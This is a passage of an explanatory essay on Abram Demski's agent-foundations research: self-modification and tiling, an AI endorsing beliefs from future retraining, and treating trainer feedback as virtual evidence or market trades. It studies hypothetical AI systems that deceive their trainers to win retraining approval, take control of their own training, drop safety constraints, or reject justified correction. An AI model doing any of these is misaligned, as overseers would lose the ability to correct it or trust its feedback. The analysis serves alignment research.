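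However, an agent can have reason to rewrite its later self even if it fully trusts that self's beliefs. Before the agent in Garrabrant's second problem learns b, it may fully trust what its later self will believe about b, but that later self will take the $10 when b is 0 and lose the bonus. An updateless agent has no reason to rewrite its later self, because that self will carry out the policy the agent has already chosen.

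Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory. According to *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, their theorem shows that one such agent has no strict preference for modifying itself, provided that it has a coherent prior and is logically omniscient. An agent that learns by thinking satisfies neither assumption. *Tiling Without Omniscience* claims to replace the omniscience assumption with a single condition on an inductor, leaving a gap that vanishes on average as the agent learns. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski reports that a limited tiling result exists for decision theory based on logical induction. His *Communication & Trust Writing Notes* (October 2025) describe an idea of Garrabrant's for improving the theorems by letting instances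 of an agent communicate.

Even a complete theorem of this kind would offer limited reassurance. An agent that does not strictly prefer to change itself may be indifferent to doing so, and could still drop a safety constraint. Tiling also preserves bad goals as readily as good ones.

### Telling deliberation from corruption

Approving all one's future beliefs creates a different danger. In *Legitimate Deliberation*, an essay from November 2025, Demski imagines an AI system that fully satisfies the reflection principle, even for beliefs it will get from retraining. Suppose the system can predict on Tuesday that its trainers will teach it on Wednesday that it should have shut down on Tuesday. Its present beliefs match its expected future ones, so it shuts down at once. Demski compares this to letting the trainers send messages back in time.

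But the system might also be able to manipulate its trainers. Suppose it has credence 0.2 that some plan is acceptable, and expects that if it deceived the trainers, they would retrain it to a credence of 0.95. Reflection then requires its current credence, conditional on deceiving them, to be 0.95. The approval it expects to have after the deception then counts as a reason to deceive them. A system that took control of its own training could approve of doing so in the same way.

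Demski proposes that the system endorse its future beliefs selectively, according to how it expects to acquire them. He distinguishes endorsement, an agent's opinion that some beliefs are worth adopting, from legitimacy, which is what the agent ought to endorse. The system would treat beliefs that result from deceiving its trainers as illegitimate, so it would keep its credence at 0.2 when considering whether to deceive them. It would still accept correction from trainers it had not misled. Demski also does not want a system to search for whatever people would endorse most, because it would probably find a flaw in their judgment.

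This goes beyond the earlier cases of drugs and drink, in which the person could be told which influence to distrust. Demski lists dozens of features that can make reasoning legitimate, such as being valid, surviving attempts to refute it, or coming from someone who was not aiming at a particular conclusion. He suspects that no simple theory will capture them all, so AI systems and people would have to improve their understanding of legitimacy together. That requires an approximate understanding to lead to a better one, and Demski admits that a system that recognizes most kinds of manipulation but misses some could easily be catastrophic.

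A commenter on the essay doubts that this process has a single endpoint. People also differ in their standards for resolving disagreements, so two groups could each improve their standards by steps they regard as legitimate and end up far apart. The proposal is also circular, even with selective endorsement, because the system's view of what counts as manipulation is itself a belief that retraining can change. If the system discounts such changes whenever they are manipulation by its current standards, it may reject a justified correction, but if it always accepts them, the original problem returns.

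### Feedback as virtual evidence

Trainers also need a way to tell a system how to reason. A classical Bayesian system learns from observations, so trainers would have to show it observations from which it could infer their advice. In Demski's dialogue about the cloth, the character Jeffrey proposes that trainers could instead supply virtual evidence directly about any proposition, including abstract ones. For example, they might give the system a likelihood ratio of 1:4 against "arguments from analogy are reliable in this subject", which would lower a credence of 0.5 to 0.2.

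Jeffrey makes this proposal in reply to his opponent's objection that uncertain evidence doesn't remove the boundary between the system and the world. The opponent argues that a camera produces likelihood ratios only if an engineer designs it to, and in that case the camera is the boundary. Jeffrey concedes this but denies that the system must represent the boundary as a special class of sensory propositions. He thinks logical uncertainty makes it impossible to separate such propositions cleanly from the rest, so trainers might as well supply evidence about any proposition. The opponent grants that this seems a useful way to train a system but still suspects that a fully Bayesian method could do the same. Neither explains how much each piece of feedback should count, which someone still has to decide.

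That decision becomes harder if the system can influence its trainers. Suppose honest trainers approve 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. Their approval then has a likelihood ratio of 4:1 in favor of the answer being good. If the system has misled them into approving 95% of answers whether good or bad, the ratio is 1:1 and their approval should not change the system's beliefs. A system that receives only the ratio "4:1" cannot make this correction. It needs a model of where the ratio came from, as the classical Bayesian recommended. Virtual evidence is therefore more useful for advice that trainers can't express as an observation than for advice from a source the system might corrupt.

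Demski has also suggested treating feedback as trades in a market like an inductor's. The deductive process then acts like a trader with unlimited money that buys every proved sentence until its price reaches $1. A trainer could be a trader with limited money who pushes a price up to, say, 80 cents. Demski thinks this would suit questions where the trainers' verdict on an answer is about as fallible as the reasoning that produced it. The feedback would influence the system's beliefs, but trainers who often gave bad advice would lose money and influence.

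This works only where something else eventually settles the bets. The deductive process can expose trainers' mistakes about whether a proof is correct. But when they advise on whether an argument about ethics is fair, there may never be a proof that shows who was right, and their influence will depend mainly on how much money the designers gave them at the start.
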